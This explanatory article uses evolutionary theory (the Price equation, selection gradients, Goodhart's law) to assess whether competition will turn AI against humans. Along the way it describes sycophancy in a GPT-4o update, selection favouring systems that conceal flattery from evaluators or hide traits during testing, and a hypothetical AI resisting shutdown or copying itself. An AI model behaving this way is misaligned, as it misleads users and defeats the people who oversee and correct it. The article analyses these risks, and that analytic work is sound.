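# Fitness Gradients and the Claim That Selection Will Turn AI Against Humans

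## What is a fitness gradient, and what does the claim say?

Natural selection happens when some heritable variants in a population leave more copies of themselves than others, so that the population changes without anyone choosing the outcome. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace proposed it in 1858 to explain living things. Biologists and philosophers have since applied the same reasoning to languages, ideas and commercial products, and some researchers now apply it to artificial intelligence. They argue that rival companies and states are creating a population of AI systems, that this population will undergo selection, and that selection will favour systems that act against human interests.

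The idea is nearly as old as Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. In "Darwin among the Machines" (1863), the English novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines would one day rule the world. He also supposed that they would treat people kindly, because they would need people to exist. Both predictions still have defenders. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, use the second as the starting point for a mathematical model.

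### Wolves, dogs and Lewontin's conditions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* opens with one of Darwin's examples. A few wolves have longer legs than the rest. They run faster, catch more prey, starve less often and so raise more pups, which grow long legs too. After enough generations, long legs are normal. *Heredity* is the tendency of offspring to resemble their parents. *Fitness* is the expected rate, relative to its rivals, at which copies of a variant appear or persist, which means surviving for a wolf and staying in use for software.

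Fitness is defined here as a rate because a count of offspring ignores how quickly they are produced. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith 2007) describes two types of organism that reproduce by splitting in two, type A after one day and type B after two. Every individual has two offspring, so counting offspring per parent shows no difference between the types. But A doubles each day while B grows by a factor of about 1.41 per day, so after ten days a single A has become 1,024 and a single B has become 32.

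The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's process to three conditions, and nearly everyone who writes about selection on AI starts from them. In the version Godfrey-Smith prefers, the members of a population vary in their traits; the variation is partly heritable, so offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals; and the variants differ in fitness, meaning that they leave different numbers of offspring, either at once or in later generations. Lewontin's earlier wording, from 1970, required fitness itself to be heritable, which is stricter than necessary. If tall individuals have more offspring and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller, even if height no longer affects success by then.

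A population can meet all three conditions without changing, for instance when selection holds it at a stable mix of variants. But the breadth of the conditions matters more for the argument about AI. The variation need not be random, the copying need not be exact, and either a harsh winter or a person can do the selecting.

Lewontin's three conditions hold for dogs just as they do for wolves, yet selection has made many dogs docile. Dogs descend from wolves, and breeders shaped them by *artificial selection*, in which people decide which variants to copy. Breeders selected many dogs for meekness and obedience, and others for fighting. *The Selfish Machine*, by Boudry and Friederich, points out that people often immediately kill a dog that turns on them, or keep it from breeding. Darwin placed *unconscious selection* between natural selection and deliberate breeding. In unconscious selection,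 people change animals by favouring the ones they like, without trying to create a breed. Subscribers who switch from one chatbot to another are arguably selecting AI in the same way.

Ordinary software already fits the pattern loosely. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety gives the example of web browsers in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the best-known statement of the worry. Browsers differ, each version resembles the one before it, and users adopt some and abandon others. Microsoft issued the last version of Internet Explorer in 2022 and moved to a browser built on the same technology as Google's Chrome. Nobody would call this a threat to humanity. Lewontin's conditions can establish that selection will act on a population, but not in which direction.

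### A slope that nobody means to climb

The *fitness gradient* is the direction of change from a population's current traits that raises fitness fastest. Biologists who measure it call it the selection gradient. Biologists often picture fitness as a landscape. On a map for wolves, for example, leg length could increase from west to east and body weight from south to north, with the height of the ground at each spot showing the fitness of a wolf with that build. A population is a scatter of points on a hillside. Wolves higher up leave more pups, and pups tend to have traits similar to their parents', so the middle of the scatter slowly moves uphill.

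Wolves can evolve longer legs without any wolf trying to have long-legged descendants. Selection acts only on variants that already exist, so each step has to improve fitness by itself. Darwin explained the vertebrate eye this way, as the result of many small improvements to a patch of light-sensitive tissue. Because each step has to help, a population can get stuck on a low hill even when a much higher one is just across the valley. The slope can also change direction when conditions change. If the fast prey die out and only the heavy prey remain, strength may start to improve fitness more than speed does. Selection also needs heredity to move a population up the slope. If pups did not take after their parents, the pups of successful wolves would land anywhere on the map, and the population would stay where it was.

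*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes a small fitness gradient built from AI agents. Each population had twenty agents, all running on the same large language model (a program trained on a large amount of text to produce more text). The agents differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for every token, or fragment of a word, that they produced. The experimenters removed any agent whose balance fell below zero and replaced it with a new one, whose prompt was a reworded copy of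 the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors.

At the starting averages, an agent lost a little over 200 units a round in either market and would go broke in about five rounds, so selection was strong. Over ten runs of the market that fined mistakes, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In the market that charged for tokens, it fell from 37% to 10%, while token use dropped from 309 to 160 per answer. By the end, prompts in the token market contained lines such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory".

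Neither the agents nor the model that reworded their prompts had access to the payment rule, and the agents had no memory and received no feedback. Accuracy collapsed in the token market, although the payment rule did not penalise it, because this model tends to get sums right when it writes out its working, so selection against written working also lowered accuracy. When Pilgrim and colleagues removed agents at random as a control, accuracy drifted up from 38% to 67%. That change was not statistically significant over ten runs, but it makes it hard to blame the collapse on the rewording. The experiment is still a toy. People wrote the market's rules, the agents never dealt with one another, and real customers would presumably notice that nine in ten sums were wrong.

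### Two meanings of "selfish"

Much of the writing on this subject turns on the word "selfish", which has a technical sense and an everyday one.

In the evolutionary sense, a variant is selfish if its traits increase its own copying and reduce that of others, regardless of any motives it may have. Biologists define altruism in a similar way. *Biological Altruism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that they measure harm and benefit in expected offspring and don't require a conscious intention to help. In the motivational sense, an agent is selfish if it pursues its own interests without concern for others.

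Selfish motives and behavior that increases fitness at others' expense can each occur without the other. Hendrycks describes the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that needs to get inside a grazing animal. It first infects an ant and makes the ant climb to the top of a blade of grass, where a cow or sheep will eat it. The fluke benefits and the ant dies, but there is no reason to think the fluke has any attitude to ants. Conversely, a rich man who cares only about himself, spends everything he has on his own comfort and leaves no children has thoroughly selfish motives but zero fitness. An AI system might be in a similar position. If it valued its own continued operation above everything and openly fought every attempt to switch it off, its developers would have good reason to delete it and never make anything like it again.

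The agents in the token market kept their costs down and gave useless answers, but like the fluke, they had no goal.

Richard Dawkins's metaphor of "selfish genes" describes genes as if they were working for their own spread. Boudry and Friederich note that the metaphor fits tame animals as easily as wild ones. One could say that a cocker spaniel's genes trick breeders into copying them by giving the dog floppy ears. Describing the genes this way is harmless, but it doesn't imply that spaniels are selfish.

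Hendrycks says explicitly that by "selfish" he means behaviour, not conscious intent. But in the same paper he describes selfish AI agents as ones that "will have no motivation to cooperate with humans", which is a claim about motives. The liver fluke example cannot support that claim, which would need a separate argument about how selection on behaviour shapes what a system wants.

### The claim in five premises

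Different authors put the argument together differently. In its fullest form it runs as follows.

1. AI systems vary, and people or other programs copy some of them, so that later systems resemble earlier ones.
2. The people who build AI are themselves products of evolution, and they compete with one another.
3. This competition decides which AI systems spread.
4. The traits that help a system spread cost humans something.
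5. People cannot, or will not, correct this.

If all five premises hold, AI systems will come to act against human interests. The fourth premise depends on the distinction between how well a system scores or spreads and how good its behaviour is for people (its *human utility*), and the argument requires the two to diverge.

Hardly anyone disputes a weak form of the first premise, but people disagree about how Darwinian the process is. Boudry and Friederich observe that AI companies borrow freely from one another, which mixes the lines of descent, and that engineers sometimes replace a whole design where evolution would have adjusted it gradually. Harris (2026) similarly notes in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* that mutations in DNA are random, while an AI designing its successor would direct the changes. Lewontin's conditions can still apply to AI despite these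 differences, but the differences make it riskier to extend conclusions about animals to AI.

The second premise mentions the builders' own evolution, which could matter in two separate ways. The first is rivalry. On this view, evolution left people with a desire for status, resources and power, which drives the race to build AI. *Why AI Risk Might Not Be About Superintelligence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, locates the danger in builders whose biology and culture lead them to give AI everything that a Darwinian process requires. It is not clear how much this argument depends on biology. A company has to compete to stay solvent, whatever the origin of its managers' ambitions, and the remaining premises would be the same if people had learned to be competitive rather than evolved to be.

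The other way is through training data. Language models learn from an enormous amount of writing by humans, who did evolve, and in that writing people bargain, flatter, lie and cling to life. A model that imitates it might pick up some of this conduct even if no population of AI systems ever underwent selection. The training-data route therefore doesn't need the third premise, and someone could reject everything Hendrycks says about competition and still worry about what models learn from their data. The view opposed to both routes, which Boudry and Friederich trace to Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, is that AI will lack a drive for dominance because it did not evolve.

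The third and fourth premises draw the most criticism. Boudry and Friederich argue that people still decide which systems get built and released, and that GPT-4 did not bring about GPT-5 by competing in the wild. In an essay for the website Human Progress, Boudry adds that customers want friendly, accurate assistants, so present pressures mostly favour the opposite of selfishness. Hendrycks can accept part of this, since his own list of traits that would help an AI spread begins with being useful to its user. The list also includes merely appearing useful, being hard to switch off and acquiring influence. How strongly selection favours usefulness over these other traits is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between markets. It also depends on who controls the copying. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry therefore distinguish, in *Evolvable AI*, between "breeder" scenarios, in which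 people set the criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment.

Hendrycks expects competition to weaken safety measures, and Müller, in an announcement by the Hungarian research network HUN-REN, warned that evolving AI systems "will be particularly hard to control". Boudry and Friederich, by contrast, expect developers to weed out systems that show signs of deceit or a desire for power. They concede that a system that understood how it was being tested might hide such traits, but reply that it would already need a selfish motive to do so, which is what the argument was supposed to explain.

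### Inevitable, likely or possible

The conclusion comes in three strengths, and evidence against one can leave the others standing.

The strongest version of the claim is that opposition between AI and people is inevitable. In lecture slides, Hendrycks (2024) wrote that "some amount of misalignment is inevitable given natural selection", where misalignment is a gap between what a system pursues and what people want from it. TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species*, a news report on the paper by Müller and colleagues, similarly states that an AI that copied itself efficiently would sooner or later divert resources that people need to survive. A single lasting counterexample would refute a claim of inevitability, and obedient dogs look like one. Defenders of the claim have to reply that control over AI will eventually fail in a way that control over dogs has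 not, which makes their case depend almost entirely on the fifth premise.

In a more moderate version of the claim, competition will turn AI against humans unless people make some effort to prevent it. This is closer to Hendrycks's 2023 paper, where natural selection "may be" a dominant force and worldwide coordination could in principle thwart it. Dogs are not a counterexample to this version, because breeding them took effort. Testing it would require knowing which traits actually help AI systems spread and how often those traits hurt people.

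In its weakest version, the claim is only that selection can turn AI against people under certain conditions. Boudry and Friederich accept this, and see a grave danger to human societies if advanced AI systems "go feral", copying themselves and competing without human supervision. In Lo and Zhao's model, selection can instead favour AI lineages that help people. AI systems that share the same technology can all fail at once, and people may choose to restore the ones that have helped them. Helping people slows a lineage's growth in normal times but works as insurance against such failures. The advantage disappears if people cannot tell which systems have been helping, or if the systems learn to restore themselves.

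## When does a fitness gradient oppose human interests?

Selection lowers the average usefulness of AI systems when the systems that spread fastest tend to be the worse ones for people. An equation from evolutionary biology makes this condition exact. George Price, a former chemist and science journalist who took up evolutionary theory in London, published it in 1970. The *Price equation* splits the change in a population's average trait into a part due to selection and a part due to imperfect copying:

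change in average z = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

*Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) explains the terms. The trait z is any number one can assign to each parent, such as a wolf's leg length. Relative fitness, w, is a parent's share of the next generation divided by its share of the present one. The average w is always 1, and a variant with w = 1.5 increases its share by half. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive when parents with a high z tend to have a high w, and negative when they tend to have a low w. Δz is the difference between a parent's trait and the average trait of its offspring, and E means an average over all parents.

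Each parent contributes offspring to the next generation in proportion to w, so that generation's average is E(w(z + Δz)). Subtracting the old average, E(z), leaves E(wz) − E(z) + E(w Δz). Because w averages 1, E(wz) − E(z) is the covariance of w and z.

Because z isn't restricted to bodies or genes, it can be human utility, U. Selection then lowers average utility whenever Cov(w, U) is negative. For example, three AI assistants with equal market shares might have utilities of 2, 4 and 6 and relative fitnesses of 1.5, 1 and 0.5, with the least useful one the fittest because it is the most fun to talk to. The covariance is −0.67, so selection alone lowers average utility from 4 to 3.33.

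The copying term can offset this loss or make it worse. For software, it covers every change between one version and the next, including deliberate repairs. If developers add one point of utility to each assistant's next version, the average ends at 4.33 despite selection. If each new version is half a point worse, the average ends at 2.83. The term also weights each change by fitness, so a three-point repair raises the average by 1.5 if made to the popular assistant but by only 0.5 if made to the unpopular one.

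If z is fitness, the covariance becomes a variance, which is never negative, so selection by itself can't lower average fitness. The statistician R. A. Fisher proved a version of this result in 1930, and Harris shows that it can fail once copies differ from their parents. Selection can lower average utility even when copying is perfect.

The Price equation is true by definition, and it cannot be used to predict anything unless one already knows who will leave more copies. Some critics have compared it to the footballer's joke that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner agrees that it cannot be used alone to make forecasts but defends it as a general definition of selection. To forecast anything about AI, one also needs to know which traits make a system spread.

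### Measuring the slope

Lande and Arnold (1983), in *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters*, showed how to measure selection on several traits of living things at once. They used multiple regression, a statistical method, to estimate how much relative fitness changes when one trait changes and the other measured traits stay fixed. The resulting numbers, one per trait, make up the selection gradient, written β. *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits*, a review of theoretical models, defines the gradient as the rate at which the logarithm of average fitness changes with the average trait, which is the slope of the hillside in the landscape picture.

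*Phenotypic selection in natural populations* (Svensson, 2023) describes the two datasets on which Lande and Arnold tried the method. One came from house sparrows that Hermon Bumpus had collected, dead and alive, after a winter storm. The gradients on size ran from −0.27 to −0.52, so an increase of one standard deviation in a trait went with a 27% to 52% fall in relative fitness. The other came from bugs that Arnold collected after a storm on Lake Michigan. Their gradient was −0.74 for wing length but +0.58 for thorax size. Bugs with a large thorax presumably tend to have long wings too, so looking at either trait alone could have hidden much of the selection.

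A gradient of this kind is still only a correlation. Male birds in good condition may grow long tails and also win more mates, even if the tails don't help them win mates. Malte Andersson tested this in African widowbirds by cutting and gluing their tails, and found that longer tails did increase mating success. Similarly, if a rich company's AI assistants are unusually polite and also spread widely, its advertising budget could explain their spread. To test whether politeness contributed, an experimenter would have to change the politeness and leave the rest of the product alone.

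A straight line can also be a poor fit to the relationship between a trait and fitness. For example, charm might help an assistant up to a point and then make people suspicious. Gardner points out that the slope of the best-fitting line, multiplied by the variance of the trait, still gives the correct selection term for the present generation, but understanding the cause takes more care. *The general version of Hamilton's rule* describes how an equation of this type can rest on a model of fitness that is too simple or too complicated, just as an ordinary statistical model can be.

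### What the population has to offer

Selection on parents changes the next generation only to the extent that offspring inherit the traits. The *multivariate breeder's equation* combines the two steps:

R = Gβ

R is the change in each average trait over one generation. G is a table that describes the heritable variation in the population. Its diagonal holds the variance of each trait, which is large when the available variants differ a lot. The other entries hold covariances, which describe which traits come together. LibreTexts' *The Response of Multiple Traits to Selection* writes the equation out for two traits. With V for a variance and C for the covariance between the traits, it reads:

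R₁ = V₁β₁ + Cβ₂

R₂ = V₂β₂ + Cβ₁

The first product in each line is the direct response to selection on that trait. The second is an indirect response, in which the trait changes because it is correlated with another trait under selection. An indirect response can account for all of the harm to a trait, as it did for accuracy in Pilgrim and colleagues' token market.

This example has two traits, capability and skill at impressing evaluators, the people who decide which systems to keep. Both traits help a system spread, with β = (0.5, 0.3). People benefit from capability, but skill at impressing misleads them, and each unit of it does twice as much harm as a unit of capability does good, so U = capability − 2 × skill at impressing. Both traits have variance 1, and only their covariance differs from row to row.

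| Covariance between the traits | Change in capability | Change in skill at impressing | Change in utility | Change in relative fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.50 | +0.30 | −0.10 | +0.34 |
| −0.5 | +0.35 | +0.05 | +0.25 | +0.19 |
| +0.5 | +0.65 | +0.55 | −0.45 | +0.49 |

The last column compares the next generation with the average of the present one. All three populations have the same gradient, and fitness rises in each, but people gain in one and lose in the other two. People neither gain nor lose when the covariance is about −0.14. If the variants' utilities depend only on these traits and copying is faithful, the utility column also equals Cov(w, U) from the Price equation.

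The covariance might be negative if developers must split a fixed training budget between solving problems and polish, or positive if a better understanding of people makes a system both more helpful and more persuasive. It isn't obvious which is more realistic, and the answer could differ between kinds of AI. In a model of self-designing AI, Harris assumes that capability and deception vary independently, as in the first row. Selection raises both in that model.

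People can also change the outcome without changing the gradient. If every available system were equally good at impressing evaluators, selection could not act on that trait, because it would have no variance. Selection would then raise utility by 0.50 per generation, even though the evaluators would be as gullible as before.

Gradients of 0.5 and 0.3 are large compared with those measured in wild populations. Svensson cites a survey of published estimates with an average of 0.16, and a later analysis of a small group of repeated studies in which the figure was as low as 0.05 after allowing for sampling error. Reducing both gradients by the same proportion would slow the changes without altering the signs in the table.

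The signs are less secure over many generations, because adding up the same change each year assumes that G and β stay constant. Svensson explains that correlated traits can make a population follow a curved path up a fitness peak, which delays its arrival but may not prevent it. A covariance of −0.5 could therefore protect people for a while and then stop protecting them, if the peak combines high capability with great skill at impressing. A new training method that delivers both would have a similar effect.

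Unmeasured traits are another source of error. *Selection and the direction of phenotypic evolution* notes that traits under selection in natural populations often fail to evolve, or evolve in the opposite direction to the one predicted, because they are correlated with unmeasured traits. A forecast about AI could go wrong in the same way if it tracked capability and skill at impressing people but missed a correlated trait, such as reluctance to admit ignorance.

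### Aligned, indifferent, opposed and adversarial

A selection pressure is *aligned* with human interests when Cov(w, U) is positive. The simulated market that fined agents for wrong answers was aligned, if people want accurate sums. A pressure is *indifferent* when the covariance is zero, as it might be if users chose assistants by the colour of the icon. It is *opposed* when the covariance is negative, and *adversarial* when the pressure rewards defeating people's attempts to correct it.

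All four terms describe a pressure on a particular population, and the wording of a payment rule does not determine which term applies. In the token market, the payment rule was indifferent to accuracy, but selection among the agents was opposed to accuracy.

The difference between an opposed and an adversarial pressure appears when people try to fix the problem. Suppose the evaluators in the worked example learn to mark systems down for flattery, and the gradient on skill at impressing drops from 0.3 to −0.2. With a covariance of zero, utility now rises by 0.90 per generation, so the correction worked and the pressure was opposed but not adversarial.

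If the evaluators can mark down only the flattery they notice, penalizing flattery gives subtle flattery an advantage over obvious flattery, and a harsher penalty makes the advantage larger. This creates a gradient towards concealment. Similarly, a breeder who culls every dog that growls might end up with dogs that bite without growling first. Neither the dogs nor the AI systems have to intend this. Some variants only have to evade the check and pass on the traits that let them do so, but if no available variant can evade it, the check still works.

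### How a good correlation fails

Even when people don't change the rules, a selection pressure aligned with human interests can come to oppose them as it gets stronger. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave *Goodhart's law* its best-known form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

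*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) uses a simple model in which a measure equals the true goal plus an error. For selection on AI, the measure is fitness, the goal is utility, and the error is everything else that helps a system spread. The paper examines what happens to the goal when only the candidates that score highest on the measure are kept, and the cutoff rises.

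The effect of selection depends on how often very large errors occur. If utility and error both follow a bell curve, the correlation between fitness and utility among the survivors shrinks extremely slowly towards zero, while average utility keeps rising. If utility has a ceiling and error follows an exponential distribution, which makes large errors somewhat more common, average utility rises and then levels off. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a weak Goodhart's law because further selection stops helping but does no harm.

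The strong form appears when utility has a ceiling and the error follows a power law, a distribution in which extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. As selection gets stricter, average utility first rises, then falls sharply to the level it would have had without selection. Among the survivors, higher fitness then goes with lower utility. A candidate with low utility needs a large error to survive, and under a power law, errors that exceed a high threshold tend to exceed it by a lot. Low-utility candidates are therefore overrepresented among the highest scores.

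The outcome can be even worse if the rare, extreme errors are concentrated among harmful candidates. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which average utility then falls without limit. Their case is artificial, but one can imagine a milder version, since a manipulative system could plausibly be far more popular than its usefulness justifies.

Strict selection can do harm even when the measure correlates highly with utility. As a rough guide for heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate that with a correlation of 0.9, it is unsafe to select much more strictly than the top half of candidates. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14%, and safely choosing the top 1% would take a correlation of 0.99995. These figures don't apply to every distribution. When utility and error both follow power laws and the error has the heavier tail, the harm starts only under much stricter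 selection. When utility has the heavier tail, the correlation among the survivors approaches 1 and the measure becomes excellent.

Even a mild preference for one assistant over another could add up to very strong selection if buyers keep preferring the same things. For example, if a population has 1,024 variants and the less fit half disappears in each generation, only one variant is left after ten generations.

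El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated an algorithm that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the algorithm has already shown. They scored 100,000 versions of the algorithm with a measure that underestimated this drift but had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's real satisfaction. The best version for the user achieved a satisfaction score of 56,539, while the version that did best on the measure achieved only 986. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard this toy model as compelling evidence about real recommendation systems, but it does show that a measure can correlate fairly well with satisfaction across all candidates even when the candidate it ranks highest is very bad for the user.

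Most of their theorems assume that the error is independent of the goal, which would often be false for AI. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops that assumption and treats the correlation as only a first check, before examining what happens to the goal itself. The second check is necessary because, in the bell-curve case, utility keeps rising while the correlation fades. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) applies the same analysis to training AI models, where the score that training improves is at best a stand-in for what people want.

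None of this shows what the errors look like for AI systems competing in a real market, and past success may not show it either. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes "extremal Goodhart", in which strong optimisation moves into a range where the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds, even though there may have been no sign of trouble under weak optimisation.

### What the formulas leave out

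The gradient can change with the environment, as it would for wolves if their fast prey died out. An AI system's environment includes its users, and the system may change them. A β estimated before people came to rely on AI assistants might not predict selection afterwards.

A variant's fitness also depends on its rivals. Skill at impressing evaluators may raise fitness a lot when rival systems are blunt and very little when they are all charming. The Price equation still holds, because it uses whatever fitnesses the variants turn out to have, but a forecast based on today's β can fail. Gardner explains that biologists can divide the covariance between a trait and fitness into a part within groups and a part between groups. The two parts may have opposite signs. For example, an assistant that flatters its evaluators might win every comparison inside a company, while companies that sell flattering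 assistants lose customers to companies that don't.

Average utility also leaves out interactions. A thousand trading programs could each be useful to their owners and still crash a market together, and a sum of their separate utilities would not reflect the crash.

The formulas also treat U as a single number, although people disagree about what is good for them. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that there is no reliable algorithm for computing what a society as a whole would want. In the worked example with zero covariance, selection lowers U by 0.10 per generation for someone who thinks a unit of skill at impressing does twice as much harm as a unit of capability does good, but raises it by 0.05 for someone who thinks it does one and a half times as much. The company that sells the system may count skill at impressing as a benefit.

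## What plays the part of fitness for an AI system?

A wolf's fitness depends on how many pups it raises and how soon. What counts as fitness is less obvious for an AI system, because four processes can affect which systems exist in the future. Training changes a model's *weights*, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Developers choose which versions to keep, and customers choose which products to use. AI systems might also copy themselves or one another. Anyone making a claim about the direction of the fitness gradient has to specify which of these processes they mean.

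| Process | What varies | What carries over | What counts as fitness | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight updates in training | Usually one model, with no rivals | The weights from the previous step | A low loss or a high reward | The developer |
| Developers' choice among variants | Candidate models, settings, agent code | Weights, code and methods that go into the next version | Test results, user trials, staff judgement | The developer |
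| Adoption by customers | Rival products, versions and prompts | Whatever sellers keep or imitate | Sales, usage, renewals | Customers, within prices and rules that others set |
| Copying by AI systems | Copies with different weights, code or instructions | Whatever the copying process preserves | Getting computing power and avoiding deletion | Nobody in particular |

Developers control the selection criterion during training and when they choose among variants. They only partly influence what customers want, and they might have no influence over systems that copied themselves. "Fitness" is a poor term for what guides weight updates, since an ordinary training run has no population.

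### Training without a population

Developers train nearly all large AI models by *gradient descent*, which repeats four steps:

1. The training program gives the model a batch of examples and computes the *loss*, a number that is high when the model's outputs are bad by the developer's standard.
2. It uses calculus to work out how the loss would change if each weight increased slightly.
3. It moves every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss.
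4. It overwrites the old weights and starts again with another batch.

The model has no rivals and leaves no offspring, so the process fails the first of Lewontin's conditions, variation.

A model with a single weight, θ, shows the difference. Suppose its score is 25 − (θ − 5)², which is highest when θ is 5. Raising a score is the same as lowering a loss with the sign reversed. When θ is 3, the slope of the score is 4, so with a step size of 0.1 the program raises θ by 0.4, to 3.4.

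Selection needs dials with different settings. Suppose equal numbers of dials are set to 2, 3 and 4, with scores of 16, 21 and 24. If each leaves copies in proportion to its score, the average setting rises from 3 to about 3.13. But if every dial is at 3, selection can't move the average at all. Gradient descent would still move a dial from 3 to 3.4, because it calculates the slope of the score and doesn't need an example of a better dial. Training can therefore give a model a trait that no earlier version had to any degree, whereas selection can spread a trait only after a variant with it appears.

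A gene spreads when its effects increase its own copying, whereas a training step changes a model's weights because the change lowers the loss. Training would therefore favour a tendency in the model to get itself copied only if that tendency also lowered the loss.

Selection and gradient descent can both have side effects. In the simulated token market, selection for short answers also made the answers wrong. In gradient descent, one weight can influence many behaviours, so training on one task can change how a model behaves on another. Pilgrim and colleagues mention that language models trained on insecure computer code began to misbehave much more broadly.

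### Evolution strategies and Frank's law

*Evolution strategies* are a family of algorithms that resemble both gradient descent and selection. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Versus Evolution Strategies* (2021) describes how they work. A program generates many candidates, often by adding random changes to a current best guess. A function written by the developer gives each candidate a fitness value, and the program generates the next candidates closer to those with the best values. The function only has to return a number, so the method works even when nobody can calculate a slope. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017) promoted the method for training neural networks.

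With the dial at 3, an evolution strategy might try settings between 2.9 and 3.1, find that the higher ones score better, and move up. This amounts to estimating the slope by comparing values at nearby points, which mathematicians call the method of *finite differences*. *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) connects the two methods.

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, goes further and derives a formula that covers both natural selection and most of the common training algorithms. He is an evolutionary biologist at the University of California, Irvine. His derivation starts from the selection term of the Price equation, which is the slope of the best-fitting line multiplied by the variance of the trait. For the three dials, the slope is 0.197 and the variance is 0.667, and their product is 0.131,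 which is the rise in the average setting. With many traits, a table like the one in the breeder's equation replaces the variance. Frank then adds the remaining influences:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

Here θ is the list of traits or weights, and Δθ is its change. The force, f, is the slope of performance. The metric, M, determines how far a given force moves θ in each direction. The bias, b, covers changes that don't come from the current slope, and ξ is random noise.

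In natural selection, M is the variation in the population. If the population shrinks towards a single point, the slope of the best-fitting line becomes the ordinary gradient from calculus, and M has to come from somewhere else. In plain gradient descent, M is the step size, which is the same in every direction. Adam, a widely used algorithm for training neural networks, adjusts the step for each weight according to past gradients. It also adds momentum, a tendency to keep going in the direction of recent steps, which Frank counts as a form of bias. He describes the record of past steps as a substitute for a population, spread over time.

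The formula also makes some differences easier to see. In nature, strong selection uses up variation as the best variants take over, which slows further change until mutation restores the variation. CMA-ES, a popular evolution strategy, avoids this problem because it is designed to generate enough variation to keep the search going. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) uses the Price equation to design new training algorithms. It also cites an evolutionary algorithm, based on a model from population genetics, that in a limiting case becomes equivalent to *stochastic gradient descent*, the version of gradient descent that estimates the slope from random batches of data.

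Frank presents his law as a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis. It is a reason to expect some of the same trouble from training as from selection, since both climb whatever slope they face, including one that leads away from what people want. But the same f can stand for a winter storm or for a scoring rule that an engineer wrote. Whether the slope opposes human interests depends on where f comes from, which the formula does not specify.

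### A thumbs-up as part of the score

In April 2025, OpenAI released and quickly withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model *sycophantic*, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or their own good. It flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

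OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and the training program makes highly rated responses more likely. This is a little like selection among responses, although the responses leave no offspring and the program updates only one model. The signals cover matters such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour.

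The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so the signal is often useful. But users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. Each change in the update had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

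The developers then had a chance to reject the new version. It did well in their standard tests and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and the company decided to launch based on the users' response. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began to restore the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

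In both training and the A/B test, user approval seems to have favoured a model that was worse for users. This fits Goodhart's law, since approval usually goes with usefulness but became a worse guide once developers gave it more weight. As far as anyone can tell, the pressure was not adversarial, because the correction worked within days. Afterwards, OpenAI promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It had also said in an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it would give long-term satisfaction more weight when collecting and using feedback.

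OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but it is the company's own early assessment, and OpenAI did not describe an experiment that separated the thumbs signal from the other changes. We also can't learn much about adoption from this case, because the update was live for only a few days and nobody knows whether customers would have kept using a flattering model or grown tired of it. People at OpenAI chose the rewards, released the model and removed it, and the model did not copy itself.

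### Writing down a fitness function

Developers can also let a program choose among variants, as long as they give it a score to use. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system for coding agents, which are AI programs that write and edit software. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove the change is an improvement. Such proofs are practically impossible to find for real AI systems, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tries changes and tests the results.

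It starts from one agent, which consists of a language model and some code around it. The code gives the model tools for running commands and editing files. The language model's weights never change, so only the surrounding code can vary and pass to the next generation. In each round, the system goes through the following steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. A high score on a coding benchmark raises an agent's chance, and having many children already lowers it.
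2. The parent examines the records of its own test results and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. It writes the feature into a copy of its own code, which produces a child.
4. The system tests the child on the benchmark and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

An agent's fitness is its chance of becoming a parent, which depends mostly on its benchmark score. Every agent in the archive keeps some chance, even if it scored badly. This helps the system escape local optima, where ordinary selection can get stuck. The best agent's lineage included two agents that scored worse than their parents.

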